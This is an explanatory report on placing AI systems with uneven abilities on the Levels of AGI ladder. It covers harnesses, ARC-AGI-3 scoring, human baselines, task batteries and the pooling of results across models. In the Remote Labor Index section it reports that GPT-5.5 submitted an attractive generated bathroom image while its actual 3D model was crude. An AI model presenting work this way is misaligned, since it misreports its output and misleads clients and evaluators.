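# How to assign an AI system with uneven abilities to a single capability level

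## What it means to put an AI system on a level, and why uneven abilities make it hard

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system roughly as capable as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article about military technology. Starting in 2001, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it among computer scientists as a term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Murray Shanahan's 2015 book emphasizes the ability to learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that existing chatbots were already AGIs because they could discuss a wide range of topics and work in several languages. These definitions differ on how wide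 the range of tasks must be and which people the system is compared with, so two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind reviewed nine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and proposed ranking systems by level instead of setting a single threshold. Their precedent for these "Levels of AGI" was the standard set of levels for driving automation, which gave people a shared way to discuss policy and progress on cars that partly drive themselves. In this report, "placement" means both assigning a system to a level and the level it receives.

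### The Levels of AGI

The ladder has five levels of performance above a zero level for things that are not AI. Each level has a narrow version, for systems with a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general version. The examples are from Morris and colleagues.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
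| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

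The percentiles refer to "skilled adults", meaning adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Reaching the 50th percentile of that group is a good deal harder than beating the median adult. Level 1 compares a system with an unskilled person and Level 2 with skilled ones, so Level 1 covers a wide range. It includes a system that writes better than most people but worse than the median skilled writer.

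Morris and colleagues define a general system as one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. Physical skills make a system more general in their view, but a system can be an AGI without them. Consciousness and human-like thinking are not required either, because the ladder ranks systems by what they can do, not how they do it. A system that could do the work qualifies even if it is not in use anywhere, whatever the law or its owner allows.

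To reach a general level, a system must perform at that level or above on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI could be Superhuman at a few tasks and still be rated Competent.

Morris and colleagues applied this to the leading chatbots of September 2023. They judged ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 to be Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and those requiring factual accuracy. They therefore placed the systems at Level 1, Emerging AGI, overall. That placement is now out of date, because several generations of newer models have replaced those systems and AI has since had some of its greatest successes in mathematics. The placement was also less rigorous than the percentiles suggest. Morris and colleagues called their assignments approximate and said that unambiguous ones would need a standard set of tasks, which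 they did not propose.

The lasting part of the exercise is the difficulty they had in carrying it out. The chatbots' abilities spanned two levels, so someone had to decide which level counted.

### Jaggedness

Researchers now call this unevenness jaggedness, but the observation is older than the word. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could fairly easily reach adult standards at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation for this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving sight and movement for so long that people see and walk without effort and do not notice how much work it takes. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it, but it may be easy for a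 machine. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan does not accept the paradox as a law. He thinks it reflects which problems AI researchers found worth working on, and that it cannot predict which ones will turn out to be easy.

The Levels of AGI leave out physical tasks, so the mobility half of Moravec's contrast doesn't affect a system's level. Much unevenness remains among non-physical tasks. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could pick up complex language tasks from a handful of examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. No one would have expected this from Moravec's paradox, because arithmetic was what computers had always done best.

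The word "jagged" came into use through a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested how GPT-4, then the most capable model available, affected the work of 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants on realistic consulting tasks. Everyone first did a similar task unaided as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it.

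About half of the consultants had to develop a shoe for a neglected market through 18 small tasks, from listing ideas to writing a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 was useful for this kind of work. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks on average and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders scored their answers about 32% higher. The other consultants had to tell a company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and a set of interviews in which a careful reader would find details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of them got it right, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with both GPT-4 and the training. Graders who did not know the correct answer still found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

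Dell'Acqua and colleagues described the limit of what AI can do as a jagged frontier, because two tasks that look equally hard to a professional can lie on opposite sides of it. Their experiment is good evidence that such pairs exist, but it cannot show how common they are. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would struggle with it, and that it was the only task of its kind. The experiment also measured people working with a model, whereas a capability level normally describes the system itself. Some of the drop in performance came from consultants trusting GPT-4 too much.

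A system's average score can also understate how often users meet its weak spots. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, safe where the pylons stand close together and dangerous where they are far apart. (Gans credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.) Suppose that spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Similarly, a model can improve steadily on average while its users still meet its weak spots more often than the average suggests. This error arises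 when a tester gives every span equal weight, although users spend more of their time on the long ones. It would go away if the tester drew tasks in the proportions users bring them, but the average would still not show where the weak spots are.

By late 2026, AI systems had become very capable at the tasks they did best. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He said he found it while "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library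 of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

That same month Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects that a model completes at least as well as a human professional did. That was about twice the score of the next best model on the page, but Claude Fable 5.2 still did worse than the professional on nearly six projects in ten.

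The contrast between these two results is easy to overstate. A mathematician guided the proof, and nothing establishes that the model used was Fable 5.2. The freelancers are also a demanding comparison, since most people would do badly on most of those projects too. But a person who could help settle the Riemann hypothesis would not usually lose to an average freelancer at so much routine professional work, and the word "jagged" describes this kind of surprising unevenness.

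It is less clear what the low points look like now. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, wrote in September that AI models can still make basic blunders. Two months later Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that the gaps in the newest model were no longer simple errors. Mollick, who had worked on the consultants experiment, asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Checks turned up no major mistakes, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes once it was pointed out, but identified none of them unprompted. Mollick was unsure whether to call this a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or a badly specified request. This is one user's experience with a handful of projects,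 but it suggests that the remaining weaknesses may be hard to score at all. Mollick called the model "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", by a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer.

People's abilities are uneven too, and even the average across a large group is higher in some areas than in others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a model as jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the usual human one. A model counts as smooth if it has the human pattern, or if it is better than people by the same margin at everything. So a system can be human-level on average and still have strengths and weaknesses very unlike a person's.

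People rely on the human pattern whenever they judge one another. An employer who learns that an applicant has a doctorate in physics does not check whether the applicant can follow written instructions, because in people the first ability is good evidence of the second. For the same reason, a short exam can stand in for tests of many abilities. That inference is unsafe with a jagged system, so anyone who wants to know whether it has a particular ability has to test for it.

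### The choices behind a placement

An AI system with uneven abilities can land on different levels depending on which tasks the tester chooses and how they combine the scores, decisions that testers sometimes make without noticing. These decisions would hardly matter for a system that scored between the 50th and 90th percentiles of skilled adults on every task, because it would be rated Competent either way.

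Anyone assigning a level has to decide exactly what to test. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert, but added that it might only be Competent in practice because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. A language model raises the same problem because how much it can do depends on its harness, the software that passes it inputs, keeps its notes and gives it tools.

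The placement also depends on the battery, the set of tasks used to test the system. Levels of AGI calls for a wide range of tasks but doesn't specify which ones to include, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. The models of 2026 would look more capable on a battery heavy in mathematics than on one made up of freelance projects.

The scores also need a human baseline, meaning the results of a stated group of people on the same tasks. That group could be all adults, adults with the relevant skill, or working professionals, and a system can score higher than the first group but lower than the last.

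An aggregation rule then turns many scores into one level. The 2023 ladder bases the level on performance on most tasks, while the 2026 paper on jaggedness, which has the same lead author, bases it on the floor of a system's general capability.

Someone also needs the authority to assign a system to a level and make others accept the assignment. In 2023, researchers at Google placed four chatbots, two of them made by Google, on the lowest general level. They did so in a position paper, so the placement had only the authority of an opinion.

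## Deciding what exactly is being tested

A placement usually names a model, such as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in September 2026. Testers also have to choose a harness, decide whether the model may run code or search the web, and set how much it reasons before it answers. They then decide how many attempts it gets, how much time and money it can use, and whether it works alone or in a group of agents. These choices and the exact version of the model make up a configuration, and any score or level belongs to that configuration. On one test, changing only the harness raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98%.

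### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

That test was ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of AI, launched in March 2026. Its co-founder François Chollet thinks of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, so the test consists of 135 small puzzle games that players have to learn from scratch. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and they are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. In later levels, players have to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

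*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes a score based on how many actions a player uses. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions. A model that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)² = 25% on that level, and a model that takes 100 actions scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. A model can earn a small bonus on a level by beating the baseline, but its score for a game cannot exceed 100%. The final score is the average across games. ARC Prize made 25 of the games public and tests commercial models on 55 others, the "semi-private" set, which it keeps off the web.

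To get the baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play the games in a testing centre in San Francisco. It puts their number at about 500, though the paper gives 486 and a separate account of the data gives 458. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Around ten people tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

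This standard is higher than it sounds, because it leaves out the people who got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* records 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. OpenAI estimated from the same kind of records that the average tester would score 48%. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that some of the people who tried each game solved it.

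### One model, two harnesses

At launch, no leading model scored above 1% on ARC Prize's benchmark. ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and described this as testing without a harness. But software still had to show the model each grid and carry its last reply forward, and ARC Prize now calls that software the Standard harness.

In July, OpenAI argued that this software was holding its models back. The models write private reasoning before each reply, and the software discarded it after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI was testing, could see its past moves and brief notes on them but not its reasoning, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest messages. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that Sol's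 score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it reran them with the reasoning retained and with "compaction", which summarises old messages instead of deleting them. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoided company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize then found an even larger effect itself. For *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, it ran Astra on the semi-private games with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, a harness that retains the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize can't read that reasoning.

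| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

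Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. This is surprising if the benefit comes from retained reasoning, since there should have been little to retain. Compaction may explain the result, but ARC Prize did not test the two features separately. It also ran each configuration only once, so small gaps, such as the one between 98.6% and 99.9%, may be due to chance.

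The adapter runs were cheaper at every level of effort, presumably because the model did not have to keep redoing its own work. Astra at maximum effort in the adapter also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. So Astra is above the baseline with one harness and well below it with the other. (Even 62.7% might beat the average participant, although OpenAI's 48% estimate is for a different set of games.)

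ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built. ARC Prize did not claim that either score showed that Astra was an AGI.

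The choice of harness can change which model comes out ahead. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives December scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness. But GPT-6.2 reached 100% with the adapter, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists it at that score, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. People easily lose track of the harness when they repeat scores. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The technology site TNW did too, but later pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

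### Whether to test the model or the whole system

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system, including any tools built into it. They argue that isolating the model is becoming impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. Even ARC Prize, which gives models no tools, acknowledges that a model might be using some on its developer's servers, where testers can't see them. Burnell and colleagues add that testing the model alone gives little indication of how the system will perform in use. They also compare AI systems to the human brain, which has connected modules that do different jobs.

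They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone builds better software around it. This is like concluding that a person got cleverer by getting a calculator.

How serious this is depends on what the harness contains. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses after seeing only three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another, it scored 0% either way. Neither game was among the three the researchers had seen. ARC Prize concluded that harnesses built for particular games don't carry over to new ones, but this harness worked on the first game and failed on the second, which only 2 of 14 people finished. The result shows that a harness can supply most of what a model needs for a particular game, and a score earned that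 way partly measures the work of the people who wrote the harness.

The calculator objection has less force against the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's customers get retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in its coding product Codex, and neither feature contains advice about puzzle games. The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. Step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outsiders applied to language models, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best harness ideas will keep moving into models. A tester who insisted on the bare model would have to count the same technique as outside help until a developer built it into the model, and as the model's own ability afterward.

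A level is supposed to describe what a system can do, so it is better to assign the level to the system people actually use. Testers should choose the harness before testing starts and keep it the same for the whole battery. Otherwise engineers could build a different harness for each test, and the resulting profile would describe a system that nobody can use. The calculator objection still limits what the level applies to, so a level that Astra earns in the adapter doesn't apply to Astra in another harness.

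### Fairness to the human comparison group

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize cautions that these results reflect the model and its tools together, and that they cannot be compared with the human results because the human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

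Burnell and colleagues say that human participants should at least get the same tools as the AI. That would be easy with a notepad. Giving members of the public a code interpreter would formally equalise the conditions, but it would help few of them because most can't program. A baseline of programmers would be a more demanding comparison.

For some abilities, it is better to test the AI without the tool. Burnell and colleagues use the example of testing memory for historical events. A system that can search the internet will do well whether or not it remembers anything.

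Neither of ARC Prize's two main harnesses quite matches the conditions the human participants had. The Standard harness lets a model keep written notes, which the participants could not do, but it discards the model's reasoning after each move, whereas people remember at least some of what they were just thinking. Retaining the reasoning gives the model a similar memory, though probably a more detailed one than any person could have.

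### Attempts, budgets and teams

The number of attempts can matter as much as the harness. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering software. If a system has a 50% chance of success on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in four is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The 94% figure describes the system's ability fairly if it can tell which attempt worked, as it often can with code, but is misleading if a user would have to pick the right answer out of four. The participants in ARC Prize's study had one attempt per game.

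Budgets matter too. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its participants roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. A company deciding whom to hire would care about that difference, but a level based only on performance doesn't reflect it. The tester's time can also be a limit. ARC Prize's page on *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort only, because there was no time to test the model at maximum effort.

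Some harnesses run several agents at once. The company Symbolica built one for ARC-AGI-3 in which a lead agent never acts in the game directly but delegates to other agents, which send back short summaries. This harness solved all three games that were public at the time. A team like this can reasonably be assigned a level, but the human baseline came from people playing alone.

### Why different models' achievements don't add up

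An AI system's capability profile should not include results produced by its developer's other models. Around the time of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Astra's profile should not credit it with finding the proof.

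Pooling scores from different models is especially misleading when their abilities are uneven. If one model is at the 95th percentile of people in mathematics and the 30th in writing, and another has those scores reversed, taking the better score for each ability gives a profile at the 95th percentile in both. Neither model can do a job that needs both abilities at that level. Pooling also hides the low scores that made the models hard to assign to a single level.

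The same thing can happen within a single test. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran every game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score. They state this rule, but neither model produced the 99% alone.

A company could make such a combination legitimate by selling a product that sends each task to the model best suited to it. A tester could then assign the product a level as a single system. The product would have to choose a model for each task without seeing the scores first, and its mistakes in choosing would count against it.

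### What a placement should state

The entries on the right are for Astra's 99.9% run.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and date of the test | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Harness | What it retains between steps, and whether someone built it for this test | Provider Adapter: retained reasoning and compaction, both also used in OpenAI's products |
| Tools | What the system could use, and whether the human participants had the same | None added by ARC Prize; participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad |
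| Reasoning effort | The setting, and which others the tester tried | High; five others tried |
| Attempts | How many, and who or what picked the result that counted | One run |
| Budget | Limits on money, time or actions, and what the run used | $18,817 for 55 games |
| Agents | How many, and whether they were copies of one model | One |

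## Choosing the set of tasks that decides whether a system counts as general

After fixing the configuration, a tester has to choose the battery of tasks, and that choice can matter as much as the harness. GDPval, which OpenAI built, and the Remote Labor Index both consist of digital work of the kind people do for pay. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did at least as well as a professional on 71% of GDPval tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, however, it scored 2.5%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

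The Levels of AGI ladder requires good performance on most cognitive tasks but doesn't list them. Testers have mainly drawn their tasks from theories of human mental abilities, paid work, problems that are new to the system, or short lists of difficult feats.

### Human mental abilities

Psychologists have found over more than a century of mental testing that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Scores on some tests are especially closely related. For example, someone with a large vocabulary usually knows a lot of facts. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding groups of closely related tests. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which combines the work of three psychologists, uses the results to arrange abilities in three layers. The bottom layer holds many narrow abilities, such as remembering which items go together. Related narrow abilities form broad ones, such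 as visual processing. The top layer is the general factor, which reflects the tendency of people who do well in one broad area to do well in the rest. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians use now follow this scheme.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used the theory to build a battery of tests for AI. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. The battery covers ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. The tasks are often simple, such as saying what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, judging whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, or recalling an address the user mentioned earlier that day.

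Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also have ten categories, which they call faculties, but based them on brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores. The two lists divide the mind quite differently.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | A domain | Part of memory |
| Reading and writing | A domain | Reading is in perception, writing in generation |
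| Mathematics | A domain | Part of reasoning and of problem solving |
| Reasoning | A domain, which includes planning and understanding other minds | A faculty, with planning moved to executive functions |
| Memory | Three domains: working memory, long-term storage and retrieval | One faculty, with working memory moved to executive functions |
| Learning | Mostly within long-term storage | A faculty |
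| Vision and hearing | One domain each | Both in perception |
| Speed | A domain | Not a faculty |
| Attention | No domain | A faculty |
| Metacognition | No domain; the closest item is avoiding made-up facts (4%) | A faculty |
| Social abilities | No domain; understanding other minds counts for 2% | A faculty |
| Movement | Only moving a mouse pointer (1%) | Motor control is in generation |

Three of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use (knowledge, literacy and mathematics) cover what schools teach, which is also what language models learn most easily from text. Burnell and colleagues give more space to managing one's own thinking and dealing with other people. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to record it throughout.

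Neither list is a finished set of tests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can grade a system using the best tests available. This keeps the set of tests from going out of date, but two careful graders can reach different scores. When Burnell and colleagues announced their framework in March 2026, they also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These faculties, half of their list, had the largest gaps in testing.

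In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues point out that such lists, with ten or twenty categories, are short enough to take in at a glance and usually detailed enough to show where a system is strong or weak. But the categories are based on human abilities, so a tester who relies on them may overlook abilities that people lack. It is also unclear how well a machine's score on a memory or attention test predicts its usefulness at work. Burnell and colleagues expect each faculty to matter in practice, but say that researchers still have to show this.

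### Paid work

A set of test tasks drawn from paid work avoids that last problem, because someone already wants those tasks done. The obvious source is O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. Morris and colleagues report that O*NET lists 232 work activities and that ESCO, a European counterpart, lists about 14,000 skills. Testing everything on a list that long is impractical, and any shorter selection needs a justification.

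To choose tasks for GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. It used O*NET to identify 44 occupations with mostly digital tasks in those industries, and experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. Brand and Burnham describe the resulting tasks as mostly research and writing.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wanted whole projects that a client had paid for. They found O*NET better suited to long-term jobs than to freelance work, so they started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers. They excluded categories that involve physical labour, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded back-end programming, because judges could not easily inspect it in a web viewer. That left 43 categories,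 and the final 240 projects cover 23 of them.

Most of the projects came from freelancers, who received an average of $41 for a sample of past work. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the freelancer's finished work. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on a project, though half of the projects took less than 11.5 hours. Three human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. At launch the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost everything the AI systems produced was unacceptable, so judges who rejected everything would have agreed every time.

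Software has not been able to replace these judges. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The automated judge then passed 18.8% of the work by Claude Opus 4.8, while human judges passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that an image generator had made. Only someone who opened the 3D model could see that the model was a crude, untextured shape.

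In October 2025, an agent called Manus had the best score on the index, at 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the best score to about 4% by February 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% a few months later. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Some of that rise came from better harnesses. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed. By the time of the 15.8% score, systems had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised the work before submission. But the models clearly also improved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with a longer time limit and better software. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of harness, although its budget was $150 per project instead of $50.

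The selection of projects explains much of the gap between GPT-5.2's two scores. Judges on the Remote Labor Index must be able to see or hear the results, so many of its projects are in animation, product design, architecture and audio. GDPval's tasks mostly involve documents, which suit a language model better. They are also shorter, at about seven hours each, but length is probably not the main reason for the gap, because models do no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer. Models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly.

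Both batteries leave out work that depends on talking to a client or belonging to a team. Each task's brief contains everything the worker needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss really wants. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

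A low score on the Remote Labor Index also doesn't show that a system is less general than a person. The freelancers were specialists, with an average of 2,341 hours of work on Upwork, and each did projects in their own field. An architect asked to do all 240 projects would presumably fail most of them. The index compares a system with specialists in many fields, while Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with one educated adult.

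Morris and colleagues suggest that testers could also use records of what people ask AI systems to do. This would correct the error in Gans's bridge example. But people stop asking a system to do tasks it fails at, so a test built from popular requests would favour the tasks it already does well.

### Learning to solve unfamiliar problems

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that no collection of familiar tasks, however large, can measure intelligence, because developers can produce skill at almost any known task by adding training data or building in knowledge of it. In people, skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it and could probably have learned many other things instead. The chess computer Deep Blue did not acquire its skill through a general ability to learn, and it could not have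 learned anything else.

ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s, answered geometric questions of the kind found in intelligence tests. Its programmer had worked out how to solve such questions and coded the method, so the program's score mainly reflected his ability. To avoid this problem, Chollet proposes using tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. He would also leave out acquired skills such as reading and writing, arguing that a system that learns efficiently should be able to pick them up. By that standard, a tester would learn little about a system's intelligence from Hendrycks and colleagues' domains for knowledge, literacy and mathematics.

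Chollet is right that a system's skill at known tasks is weak evidence of its skill at new ones, and new tasks are where a general system should differ from a collection of narrow ones. But a capability level has to count existing skills too, because a test set of only unfamiliar puzzles would leave out most of what makes current AI systems useful. A patient benefits from a doctor's medical knowledge however quickly the doctor learned it, and the same is true of medical knowledge that a developer paid to give an AI system.

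Testers also have trouble making sure a problem is unfamiliar, because developers rarely disclose all of their training data. Even a new kind of problem doesn't stay new after publication. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in six months. A near-perfect score is still limited evidence of generality, because the benchmark's games test whether a system can work out a small set of rules in one session, a much smaller task than learning a trade or a language over several months.

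### Short lists of difficult feats

The oldest tests of machine intelligence use a single task. In Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Later proposals include making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, doing ordinary paid jobs, and creating something that the machine's designers cannot explain. A person would need many different abilities for each of these tasks, so success at one would be taken as evidence of all those abilities. This inference is unsafe when a system's abilities are uneven. Chollet adds that Turing's game relies on judges who have no definition of intelligence to apply, and that Turing meant it mainly as a device in a philosophical argument.

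A list of ten feats is harder to pass by way of one unusual strength. In December 2024, the AI sceptic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that success at eight of these ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality:

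1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same with a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
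7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written for people into a form a computer can check.

A panel of judges with wide discretion will decide the bet. Ten separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to a task at a reasonable cost. Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if he does.

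The list is easy to understand and includes tasks that few other batteries cover, such as knowing when to laugh at a film, but it leaves out nearly everything else. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the best people can do. A system that managed all the ordinary and expert tasks would still need two of the hardest four to reach the required eight, so almost no human would pass. Yet a system could pass without being able to follow a film or learn a new game. The list is therefore better suited to a bet on whether AI has become extraordinarily capable than to judging whether a system has the range of an ordinary person.

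### Physical tasks and tasks people find easy

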